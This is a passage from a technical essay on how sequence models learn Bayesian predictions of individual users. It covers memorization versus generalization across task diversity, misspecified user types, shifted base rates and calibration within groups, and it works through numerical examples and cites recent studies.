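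The two predictors are sometimes identical. The running example has only two types of user, so a training set with 800 type A users and 200 type B users gives a memorizing prior that is the same as the population prior. The number of users needed depends on how many ways people can differ.

### When networks memorize and when they generalize

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which predictor a transformer learns. The equivalent of a user was a "task", which consisted of eight hidden weights, and a history was up to 16 noisy examples of what those weights produce. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random, trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences from it, and compared the network's predictions with those of both exact predictors.

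With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor, and with more it moved gradually towards the generalizing one. Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping the tasks the same. The extra data made the network memorize more with up to about 16,000 tasks, but generalize better with about 33,000 or more, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. The researchers call the point between these two numbers the task diversity threshold.

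The outcome also depends on when training stops. Panwar and colleagues noticed that transformers can generalize to a large set of tasks early in training and later lose this ability. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied this *transient generalization* in two-layer transformers, again with eight hidden weights. Networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up memorizing, and those trained on 362 or more ended up generalizing. But with 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of the generalizing predictor and then rose.

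The threshold was a few hundred tasks in one study and over 16,000 in the other, even though both used the same kind of task with the same number of weights. The studies used different networks and noise levels and defined the threshold differently, but a difference this large suggests that neither number should be copied into a plan for collecting user data.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in one small transformer. Each of their tasks was a table of transition probabilities between ten states. Below about 94 tables, the network went on to memorize without ever learning the best generalizing method. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 it learned that method and later abandoned it, and above 7,000 it seemed to keep it for good. (The 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long the abandonment took.)

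The lower threshold depends on how fast the network learns a generalizing circuit relative to a memorizing one. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorizing easier by including the table's identity in the input, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can store. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognized table into predictions lowered the equivalent threshold by a factor of ten.

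### The trade-off between fit and complexity

A memorizing network has to store something about every training user, while a generalizing one can get by with a rule for counting choices. Wurgaft and colleagues turn this difference into a formula. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the log odds of memorizing against generalizing are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

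Here $N$ is the amount of training and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The term $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for the memorizing predictor's greater complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. As $N$ grows, the advantage in loss can outweigh the penalty. More tasks raise the penalty and shrink the advantage, which delays the switch to memorizing.

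With only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted to the networks' predictions in each setting, the formula matched those predictions closely. In the setting most like choosing between answers, where the network predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn, the rank correlation averaged 0.97. Wider networks memorized more, as if the penalty were smaller.

Carroll and colleagues use a similar account, in which memorizing is favored once $n\,\Delta\ell > \Delta\lambda \ln n$. Here $n$ is the number of training sequences (user histories, in this case), $\Delta\ell$ is how much memorizing lowers the loss per sequence, and $\Delta\lambda$ is the number of extra effective parameters it needs. If memorizing lowered the loss by 0.001 nats per history and needed 500 extra parameters, the switch to memorizing would come after about 8 million histories. If it lowered the loss by only 0.0001 nats, the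 switch would come after about 90 million. A training run could easily end before then, and the network would seem to have settled on generalizing permanently.

Researchers disagree about whether generalization above the threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained smaller networks for four times as long and saw no sign of a return to memorizing above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues also saw none, but their theory predicts that the switch should always happen eventually, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. Wurgaft and colleagues measured a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because all of these results are compatible with the switch taking longer and longer as tasks are added, and a small network may be unable to make it. A developer who trains a bigger model, or trains for longer, on the same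 number of users could bring memorization back.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing without fitting any constants. In their model there are $D$ training users, each with fixed probabilities of choosing among $K$ options, and $N$ training histories of length $T$. (They describe documents, topics and words, but the mathematics is the same.) The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each option and divides by $T + K$ at the end of the history, which is how 70 long choices in 100 became $71/102$. The two predictors become learnable at about

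$$N_{\text{generalize}} = \frac{K^2}{2TG}, \qquad N_{\text{memorize}} = \frac{DK}{T}$$

where $G$ is the average amount by which the add-one rule beats a uniform guess, in nats per choice. The first number doesn't depend on how many users there are. The second says that memorizing needs more training choices, $NT$, than there are numbers describing the training users, $DK$. Generalization comes first if $D$ is much larger than $K/(2G)$. For two options and histories of a hundred choices, that works out at about six, so three users would be too few and a thousand would be plenty. This stretches the theory, though, because the experiments used larger sets of options.

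One-layer transformers followed both scales closely. With 64 options and 32 training users, the network did worse on new users than a uniform guess. With 8,192 training users, it followed the add-one rule for both training users and new users.

### When a higher training loss is better

The optimality result implies that the memorizing predictor is best for the training set, so a network that generalizes must not have fully optimized its training objective. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "non-Bayesian". Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under a different prior, the distribution that the training tasks came from. The second description seems more useful for user models, because the developer cares about the population and uses the training set only as a stand-in for it.

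Anything that makes memorizing harder can therefore improve predictions for new users. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the diversity threshold but worsened overall performance. Making a small network deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening their larger network had no effect, so extra capacity may stop mattering once a network is large enough.

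Early stopping helps when further training would weaken generalization. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the best stopping time grew as about $M^{0.47}$ for up to roughly a thousand tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the useful training time. The developer has to choose when to stop using the loss on people the network has never trained on, because the loss on fresh histories from the training users keeps falling while the network memorizes. When Cagnetta and Christensen chose the stopping point by the loss on training topics, the loss on new topics rose steeply once there was enough data for memorization. That rise disappeared when they used the loss on new topics instead.

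### From simulated tasks to people

As Aswadi and colleagues point out, most of these experiments used a finite set of tasks but drew new sequences from it at each training step, so the network never saw the same sequence twice. A developer with user data has one fixed record per person and may train on it several times, so the network can also memorize the recorded choices. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) comes closer to this case. It exactly solves the training of a simplified transformer, with every task appearing in just one training example. The error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

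Short records offer some protection against the other kind of memorizing, in which the network learns the individual training users and treats newcomers as copies of them. If each person contributes one history, then $N = D$, and the condition $NT > DK$ reduces to $T > K$. The network can then memorize individuals only if each person's record is longer than the list of numbers needed to describe that person. With 20 answers each from people who differ in 50 independent respects, it probably couldn't learn them well enough, though this extrapolates from a theory about much simpler users.

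Even a large set of training users can include only a small fraction of the ways people differ. Suppose people vary in ten independent traits, each with three equally common levels, which makes 59,049 combinations. With 5,000 training users, a new person has about an 8% chance of matching any of them exactly. With 20 traits, the chance is about one in 700,000. A predictor that memorized its training users would then nearly always treat a new person as if they were someone with different traits.

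A network can generalize to a new person without having trained on a near-copy of them. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of hidden weights from 8 to 16 and 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from about 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and 66,000, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests why the number of tasks can be a misleading measure of diversity. It measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks span, and finds that with suitable diversity, a network can generalize to regions where the training distribution has no tasks. By analogy, a model trained on brief experts and talkative beginners might cope with a talkative expert.

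That is encouraging, but the weights in these regression experiments were independent and followed a bell curve. Human traits are correlated, and some combinations are rare, so a network needs data from more people to learn how the traits go together. A large language model has also been trained on text about many people before a developer fine-tunes it. This might lower the number of users needed, but the model's size makes memorizing easier. There seems to be no good evidence on which effect is larger.

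### More people or longer records

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analyse how to spend a fixed budget of preference judgments. With $m$ people who give $n$ judgments each, the gap between a model's training loss and its true loss depends mainly on

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

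where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one judgment to the next by the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between people. Longer records shrink only the first term, so they can't replace more people, as in the bound of Wakayama and Suzuki.

In the running example, we can use 10,000 choices to measure the loss of the predictor that always outputs 0.22. If 100 people make 100 choices each, the standard error is 0.031 nats, and unlimited choices from the same 100 people would only reduce it to 0.030. The standard error is 0.011 nats if 1,000 people make ten choices each, and 0.005 if 10,000 people make one choice each.

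Barreto and colleagues' bound is also best with one judgment per person. A sequence model needs more than that, because it can't learn how to adapt to a person from a single choice. The sensible compromise is probably to collect histories from as many people as possible, each about as long as those the model will be used on.

Public preference data rarely allow this. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses two common collections. After filtering, one has 1,287 people with about six dialogues each, and the other has 40 people with about 3,750 labelled comparisons each. The study sets aside half of the people as unseen users, so it trains on 20 people from the second collection. Success with so few people would be weak evidence about how a model learns the variety of a population.

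### Telling the two regimes apart

A developer can test whether a model mostly fits its training users or generalizes to new people by varying the number of training users while keeping the total amount of data fixed. With 100,000 choices, for example, one model could train on 100 people with 1,000 choices each, another on 1,000 people with 100 each, and a third on 10,000 people with ten each. The developer should cut all the records into histories of ten choices, so that differences in history length don't affect the comparison, and then score each model separately on new histories from its training users and on people it has never seen.

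If the model memorizes, it will do much better on its training users than on new people, and the difference will shrink as the number of users grows. Once the loss on new people stops improving, more users of the same kind probably won't help much. The scores should be separate for each history length, because a memorizing model can look fine on short histories, as the three-user example did after ten choices. A cheaper check keeps the people the same and adds more choices from each. If the loss on new people rises, the model is below its diversity threshold. (Rollouts from an empty history can also reveal a memorizing prior, as clusters at the training users' rates.)

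*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) ran the fixed-total comparison on simulated tasks, dividing 1.2 million training prompts among 24 to 192 tasks. For both kinds of learner it tested, training on more tasks narrowed the performance gap between seen and unseen tasks. For one kind, performance improved on unseen tasks but accuracy fell on the training tasks, as we would expect from the theory of the two priors.

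No one seems to have published this test on real people's histories. Centaur and the language model trained on survey and mathematics answers predicted unseen people better than their baselines, which is evidence against pure memorization but doesn't show how much adding people would have helped. The nearest attempt is *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), which split the participants of 170 studies in half, trained on varying shares of one half and tested on the other. With 10% of the data, the training method that worked better for individual responses raised accuracy on unseen participants from 71% to 75%. The amount of data grew with the number of participants, so the result can't separate the benefit of more people from the benefit of more answers.

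## Users unlike those in the training data

Tests on held-out people show how well a model predicts strangers from the population that supplied its training data. A deployed assistant will also meet people from outside that population, and they can be unfamiliar in three ways:

- The user has **a new mixture of familiar traits**, such as an expert who likes short answers when nearly all the training experts liked long ones. The prior gives this type a low probability, but not zero.
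- **No allowed type fits the user.** Exact Bayesian inference still produces a posterior, but every type in it is wrong.
- **The history is unlike anything in training**, perhaps because it is much longer. Training never constrained the network's output there, so the network may not follow Bayes' rule at all.

Exact inference can identify a user with a rare combination of preferences, given enough history. Suppose each round of the running example also includes a choice between technical and plain wording. The probability of choosing technical is again 0.1 for users who prefer plain wording and 0.7 for users who prefer technical wording. In training, 80% of users prefer short and plain answers, 19.9% long and technical ones, and 0.1% long and plain ones. When a user prefers long and plain answers, that type typically becomes the most likely after about seven rounds. The total excess loss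 is at most about 10 bits.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide up the loss that unfamiliar cases cause. They study transformers trained on simulated datasets to make Bayesian predictions. In terms of users, let $\lambda$ be the share of people met in deployment whom the prior allows for. The average loss, beyond that of a predictor told how each person behaves, is

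$$\text{coverage} + \lambda\,(\text{amortization} + \text{context} + \text{transport}) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}$$

The amortization term measures how far the network falls short of exact inference on its own training population, and the context term measures the unavoidable loss from having a limited history. The transport term is positive when users the network predicts badly are more common in deployment than in training, which can happen when familiar types appear in new proportions. The coverage term measures how far real users are from the nearest type the prior allows. The off-support term measures how much worse the network does than that nearest type on users the prior excludes.

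Suppose 10% of people choose the long answer half the time. Type B is the nearest type, and predicting 0.7 for such a person gives a loss 0.126 bits per choice higher than predicting 0.5, so the coverage term averages 0.0126 bits over everyone. Before the first choice, the model predicts 0.22, which adds a further 0.146 bits of loss for each of these people as the off-support term. This term can be negative, because a network that happened to predict 0.5 would have a lower loss than the nearest type.

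### When no type fits

Suppose one of these people has made 20 choices, 10 of them long. The odds of B against A are $0.25 \times (7/3)^{10}$, or about 1,200 to 1, so the posterior for B is 0.999 and the prediction is 0.7. After 100 choices in the same proportion, the model is even more confident in B, with odds above $10^{17}$ to 1, and it still predicts 0.7 even though only half of the person's choices were long.

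If $g$ is the user's real behaviour, the posterior generally concentrates on the type

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}\big(g \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \theta)\big)$$

When choices are independent, the average log-likelihood ratio between two types approaches the difference between their KL divergences from $g$. Here the divergence is 0.737 bits for type A and 0.126 bits for type B. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by about 1.53 on average ($2^{0.611}$), even though B doesn't match $g$ either.

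In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) credits this result to Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), among others. Jewson also points out that more data reduces the influence of a wrong prior but generally not the effect of a wrong likelihood. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves concentration for much more flexible models, so flexibility alone doesn't remove the problem.

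*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that the result needs conditions. A tie for the nearest type is a problem even in the running example. A user who chooses long 36.1% of the time is equally far from A and B, so the odds between the two types wander at random. After 100 choices, the model will assign one type a probability of at least 99% for about three quarters of such users. It will put the probability of choosing long at about 0.1 for some of them and 0.7 for others, though they all choose long at the same rate.

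The nearest type can also be a bad guide to the behaviour the developer cares about. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) finds that when the truth lies outside the prior, such networks can sacrifice fit to the answers for a better fit to the inputs. For a user model, the inputs are the questions. Suppose 90% of type B users' questions are medical, compared with 10% of type A users'. A new user asks ten medical questions and picks the short answer every time. Each question multiplies the odds of B by 9 and each short choice divides them by 3, so the odds end up at nearly 15,000 to 1 in favour of B. The model then predicts with probability 0.7 that the user will pick the long answer next.

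### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A likelihood can be wrong for everyone, not just for a few unusual users. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models from 2024 on 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule.

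In a second task, the models inferred people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally, and at 0.97 with the inferences people make about one another. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, so human reviewers might not notice when an assistant makes the same mistake about a user.

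When the likelihood is wrong, a habit can look like a preference. Suppose an assistant always lists the long answer first, and a user who doesn't care about length clicks on the first answer 70% of the time. Those clicks look the same as a type B user's. Randomizing the order of the answers would distinguish the two users, but collecting more clicks in the same order would not.

Newer models still differ from people in how they choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium products. Cues that framed the purchase as a treat made every model choose premium more often, as they do with people. According to the theory of human choice that the study tests, such cues should also make a buyer care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of model and cue combinations showed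 both changes. The study tested the models' own choices, not their predictions of people, so it matters most to developers who use language models to simulate training users.

Simulated users can also vary differently from real people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares models with people on two survey questions about consumer spending. Language models matched the typical answer about as well as the best specialized decision models, but most of the language models fitted the distribution of answers poorly. A network trained on simulated users like these would learn the wrong population prior, which might leave out some types of real people.

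### People who change

The likelihood also assumes that a user's type stays fixed. Suppose someone behaves as type A for 50 choices, 5 of them long, and then becomes type B. The early choices put the odds at about $10^{18}$ to 1 against B, and each new choice multiplies the odds in favor of B by only 2.8 on average. B therefore becomes the more likely type under the model only after about 40 more choices.

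The remedy is to have the model assume that users can change type. If it assumes a 1% chance of a switch before each choice, the probability of B never falls below 0.01, and four or five choices are usually enough to reverse the model's judgment. For people who don't change, this assumption adds at most 0.0145 bits of log loss per choice, or 1.45 bits over a hundred choices. A sequence model can learn the rate of change by itself if its training histories include people who change and the developer has kept each history in order.

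Current assistants have trouble when a user changes. *BeliefShift* (2026) observes that earlier tests of long-term memory treated users' beliefs and preferences as fixed. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates users whose preferences change after events in their lives. Later conversations mention the event but not the new preference, so the assistant has to infer it. All 25 frontier models tested sometimes answered with a preference the user no longer had. Bayesian inference that assumes a user's type never changes would produce the same error, though these were general language models and may have made it for other reasons.

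### When the network departs from Bayes' rule

The errors described so far would occur even if inference were exact, and a network can add errors of its own. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, compares networks used for this purpose with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the classical method of sampling from a posterior. When the model is wrong, Markov chain Monte Carlo still targets the posterior under that model, but a network's output can deviate from that posterior in ways that depend on its training data and architecture.

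A user who fits no type can gradually build up a history unlike those in the training data. In the running example, about 6 in 1,000 training users would make exactly 10 long choices in 20, so training pushes the network somewhat towards predicting 0.7 after such a history. Only about 3 in a million would make exactly 50 in 100. As the record of a user who chooses long half the time grows, exact inference puts more probability on the wrong answer, while similar histories become rarer in the network's training data. The network's prediction might stay at 0.7, move towards 0.5, or do something else.

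Hülskamp and colleagues found this pattern in a case where they could closely approximate the exact answer. Their network's outputs matched this approximation very well overall, and the remaining errors were concentrated on a small share of inputs, mostly of kinds that were rare in training.

Reuter and colleagues trained networks to output posteriors, then tested them on populations that differed from the training data. They measured how well a classifier could distinguish a network's samples from those of a reference method, with 0.5 meaning that it couldn't. One network inferred the hidden factors behind several measurements, which are like the user vector behind a person's answers. Doubling the variance of the weights that link factors to measurements worsened the score from 0.552 to 0.826, and quadrupling it worsened the score to 0.855. In a regression model, halving the average size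 of the coefficients worsened the score from 0.621 to 0.920. But in another regression model, quadrupling the variance of the coefficients only worsened the score from 0.839 to 0.857.

The size of a shift therefore poorly predicts how much worse the networks perform. Every coefficient in the new populations was also possible in the old ones, so these networks got worse when only the frequencies had changed. Some of the decline may be just because the networks kept the prior they had learned, which is the right thing to do without information about the change.

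Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tested unfamiliar preferences directly. They trained GPT-2 to predict a simulated person's choices from examples of that person's earlier ones. It was 92.5% accurate for new people from the training population, but 69.4% accurate for people whose preferences came from a different distribution. When the examples included how long each choice took, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. Response times help because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. If $u$ is the difference in value between two options, $z$ is the choice (coded as 1 or −1) and $t$ is the response time, the model of decision-making they use implies that

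$$u = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

The benefit was smaller with 42 real participants who chose between gambles on food. With 16 earlier choices, accuracy was 67.5% for familiar groups and 63.1% for unfamiliar ones. Adding response times raised these to 71.0% and 70.5%.

The paper calls adaptation to unseen people from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but its theorem covers only a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention. Choices carry information about how strong a preference is, because someone with a weak preference chooses less consistently. The simulated training preferences also followed bell curves, which give every possible preference at least a tiny probability. An exact Bayesian predictor would therefore eventually learn the new people's preferences, so GPT-2's drop must come from short histories, imperfect inference, or both.

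### Noticing an unfamiliar user

To check whether a user is unlike the training users, it's better to compare their log loss with that of others whom the model considers to be of the same type than with the overall average. An alarm based on the overall average would flag many ordinary people who happen to be hard to predict. After 20 choices, the average total for training users is 11.7 bits. The half-and-half user's total is 24.8 bits, but a type B user with the expected 14 long choices also has a high total, 20.0 bits.

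That alarm comes late. The model has given type B a probability of about 99% since roughly the 15th choice, but the half-and-half user's record only just looks suspicious after 20, because a real type B user has about a 5% chance of making 10 or fewer long choices by then. The alarm will also flag some real type B users. Suppose 10 users in every 1,000 are half-and-half. After 20 choices, about 5 of them and about 9 of the roughly 200 real type B users will have made between 8 and 10 long choices, which points to type B but is unusually low for it.

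Some users who fit no type have a low log loss. For a user who always chooses long, a prediction of 0.7 gives a log loss of 0.51 bits per choice, compared with 0.88 for a real type B user. A check that flags only high losses would miss this user.

A developer can detect both kinds of misfit by comparing the trained model with the generalizing predictor's add-one rule, which assumes only that each user has some fixed rate. The developer tracks the probability that each assigns to the user's history. If the user does come from the training population, the chance that the add-one rule's probability is *ever* at least 20 times the trained model's is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. Reaching that ratio takes 11 choices for a user who always chooses long and about 34 for the half-and-half user.

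Both checks work without access to the network's internals, but they need a record of what the user did. Hülskamp and colleagues describe a check that works without the true answers, by training several copies of a network independently and measuring how much their predictions disagree. With eight copies, the median disagreement was 0.0011 nats on 30 datasets of the kind the training simulations covered, and 0.0043 nats on 38 datasets that were outside that range or differed between their training and test portions. The datasets were tables rather than user histories, but the method should carry over.

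Disagreement among copies of the model probably wouldn't reveal the half-and-half user after 20 choices, because every well-trained copy would predict 0.7. It is better suited to histories for which training didn't constrain the predictions, so the copies may differ.

### Repairs and their costs

The table compares three repairs with the original two-type model. The broad prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The second repair adds an "other" type, which makes up 1% of the population and has a rate drawn from the broad prior, and reduces the shares of A and B in proportion. Tempered updating raises the likelihood to a power $w$, here 0.5, so that each choice counts half as much.

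| Model | Stranger | 2 long in 2 | 10 long in 20 | 50 long in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Broad prior | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1% "other" type | 0.223 | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.505 |
| Tempered, $w = 0.5$ | 0.220 | 0.482 | 0.667 | 0.700 |

The broad prior corrects the prediction for the half-and-half user but discards information about the population, so it gives a new user a 0.5 probability of a long choice when the correct value is 0.22. For a type A user who makes 2 long choices in 20, the total loss rises from 9.7 to 12.0 bits.

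**The "other" type** gains probability slowly, reaching a posterior of only 7% after 20 choices, 60% after 60 and 97% after 100. But it adds at most 0.0145 bits of prediction loss over an ordinary user's whole history, which makes it the best of the three methods here. It depends on a good description of what "other" people might do. If the "other" type had a separate, unknown rate for each of 20 subjects, it would have to learn all 20. After five choices in each subject, with half of all the choices long, the evidence would still favour the two original types by about nine to one. With a single rate, the same 100 choices would favour the "other" type by nearly 4,000 to one.

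**Tempering** only delays the mistake, because it doesn't change which type is nearest. It also slows learning about ordinary users. It is the right fix when a type does fit the user but the choices are less informative than they look. Suppose a user's mood at the start of each session determines whether they choose long or short, and they make that same choice five times in the session. A model that treats the choices as independent counts each session five times, and tempering with $w = 0.2$ corrects this exactly.

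Jewson reviews several ways of choosing $w$, including one that aims for intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate. When the model describes people by several numbers, a single $w$ generally can't correct the uncertainty about all of them. The Bayesian flight assistant had no limit on how much one surprising observation could change its posterior. Jewson also describes likelihoods with heavier tails, which provide such a limit.

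These repairs are harder to apply to a sequence model, which has no explicit prior to edit. The developer can broaden the learned prior by adding simulated users with unusual behaviour to the training data. This also trains the network on histories it would otherwise never see. Hiding part of a user's history has roughly the same effect as tempering, and the same drawback.

Other methods address only the network's departures from Bayes' rule. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of independently trained copies improved on the average copy in all 38 classification datasets of one benchmark, and four copies gave about 85% of the benefit of eight. This requires running several networks for every prediction. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann, 2025) uses a penalty that applies to real data even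 when the hidden variable is unknown. By Bayes' rule, $P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)$ divided by the posterior for $\theta$ must be the same for every type. After two long choices, this ratio is 0.106 for both A and B. If a network gave B a posterior of 0.85 instead of 0.925, the ratio would be 0.053 for A and 0.115 for B, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

The penalty made inference more robust even under severe misspecification, but only when the likelihood was available, and nobody has an exact likelihood for real people. It also wouldn't help with the half-and-half user. Even a perfectly consistent network would assign 99.9% probability to type B after 20 choices, because Bayes' rule gives that result when A and B are the only types allowed. Refining the estimate for that one user wouldn't help either, since no mixture of the two types can settle on 0.5 as the evidence grows.

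## Wrong base rates and overconfident profiles

A model can have the right types of user and still misjudge people because it learned how common each type is from a different population. Suppose a developer trains the network in the running example on the usual population, where 20% of users are type B, and then deploys it in a country where only 1% are, though both types behave as before.

| History | Probability of type B, model trained at 20% | Right answer at 1% |
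|---|---|---|
| none | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| long | 0.636 | 0.066 |
| long, long | 0.925 | 0.331 |
| three long | 0.988 | 0.776 |
| four long | 0.998 | 0.960 |

Of every 1,000 people in the new country, 10 are type B and 990 are type A. About 5 of the type B users and about 10 of the type A users begin with two long choices, so two thirds of the people the model treats as almost certainly type B are type A. As with the 50/50 prior, the error barely raises the average loss, adding at most 0.26 bits over a whole history.

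### Correcting for a changed population

*Shift Happens* (2021) calls this problem *prior probability shift*: the frequencies of the classes change, but the likelihoods do not. (Rabinowitz and colleagues created it on purpose when they tested their networks on agents from another population.) The correction follows from Bayes' rule in odds form:

$$\frac{P(B \mid x_{1:n})}{P(A \mid x_{1:n})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(x_{1:n} \mid B)}{P(x_{1:n} \mid A)}$$

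Only the first factor on the right depends on the population, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses the same separation to adjust a classifier's scores. If the share of type B was $\pi$ in training and is $\pi'$ now, we can divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} = 12.25 \times \frac{1/99}{1/4} = 0.495$$

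Odds of 0.495 correspond to a probability of 0.331. With more than two types, each type's posterior is multiplied by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

A sequence model outputs only a prediction, so there is no posterior to reweight directly. With two types, we can use the prediction of 0.655 to recover the probability of type B, 0.925. Correcting that probability to 0.331 changes the prediction to 0.299. With more types, a developer could reweight rollouts instead. In the two-type example, after two long choices, the developer would weight rollouts that settle near 70% by 0.01/0.2 and those that settle near 10% by 0.99/0.8. This also gives type B a probability of about 0.33.

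The correction requires knowing both the prior the network actually learned and the prior in the new population, and it assumes the likelihoods haven't changed. It can't recover a type that was absent from training, because the old prior for that type is zero.

The correction also requires the network's posterior to be accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. In the example, an overconfident network might give type B a probability of 0.99 after two long choices, instead of 0.925. The correction would enlarge this small error, giving odds of $99 \times 4/99 = 4$ and a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.331.

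Developers can sometimes estimate the new prior without learning anyone's type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) addresses this problem, using the example of a classifier used during a disease outbreak. In the new country, 10.6% of first choices will be long, so the type that chooses long more often makes up $(0.106 - 0.1)/0.6 = 0.01$ of users. Estimating this share from first choices alone takes a lot of data. With 1,000 users, the standard error is 0.016, which is larger than the share itself. With ten choices from each of the same users, it falls to about 0.003.

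### How training data acquire the wrong prior

Records rarely cover everyone equally. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, started with 98,334 users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They kept only English conversations from apparently authentic users with at least three conversations and 15 turns, which left 16,573 people. This filter is sensible for studying personalization, which requires enough text from each user, but a model trained on the remaining data would learn the prior for talkative English speakers. In the running example, if 10% of type A users and 40% of type B users passed such a filter, the two types would be equally common in the training data.

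Sampling by interaction instead of by person has a similar effect. Suppose each type A user leaves 10 choices on record and each type B user leaves 50, and the developer cuts all the records into histories of ten. Each type B user then supplies five histories, so the learned prior for type B is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 5}{0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.56$$

The network will give a stranger a 0.433 probability of choosing long, about twice the correct 0.22.

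Keeping each user's record whole only partly solves this. Each user counts once at each of the first ten positions, so the predictions there are right. But only type B users have an 11th choice in the training data, so the network can learn that anyone with more than ten choices is type B, which would be wrong for a type A user who stayed longer than those in training. It is safer to draw one fixed-length history from each user, or to weight each history by one over the number of histories that user supplied. Either method brings the prior back to 0.20.

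A prior of 0.56 can be correct, though. If the assistant forgets users between sessions, and type B users each open five times as many sessions, then 56% of the sessions it handles are with type B users. The developer has to decide whether the model will predict for a new person or a new session.

### Right on average, wrong for a minority

A prior can be right for the whole population and badly wrong for part of it. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority group that is 22.1% type B, and 10% belong to a minority group that is 1% type B. The overall share is still 20%, so the original predictor is still correct for a model that can't see the groups.

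| Of 1,000 people, those who begin with two long choices | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 104.5 | 1.5 | 106 |
| Share who are type B | 0.933 | 0.331 | 0.925 |
| Share who choose long a third time | 0.660 | 0.299 | 0.655 |

The model's prediction of 0.655 is right for the 106 people as a whole, so it passes an ordinary calibration test. For the minority, the prediction is more than double what it should be, but they make up too little of the total for this error to show in the average.

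*Calibration within groups* is the stricter requirement that, among the members of each group $g$ who receive a prediction $p$, a share $p$ behave as predicted:

$$P(x_{n+1} = \text{long} \mid \text{prediction} = p,\ g) = p$$

A model that isn't given a user's group meets this condition only if knowing the group would, on average, add no information beyond the model's prediction. Otherwise, the developer has to either give the model the group or something that predicts it, or correct the prior separately for each group.

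A test of first choices needs only about 30 people to detect the fault, because the model predicts 0.22 and the true rate is 0.106, a gap of about two standard errors at that sample size. A test on users who begin with two long choices would need nearly 500 people from the minority, since only 1.5% of the minority begin that way. The test has to be repeated for every grouping that matters, because a model can be calibrated by country but not by age.

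### What language models claim about users

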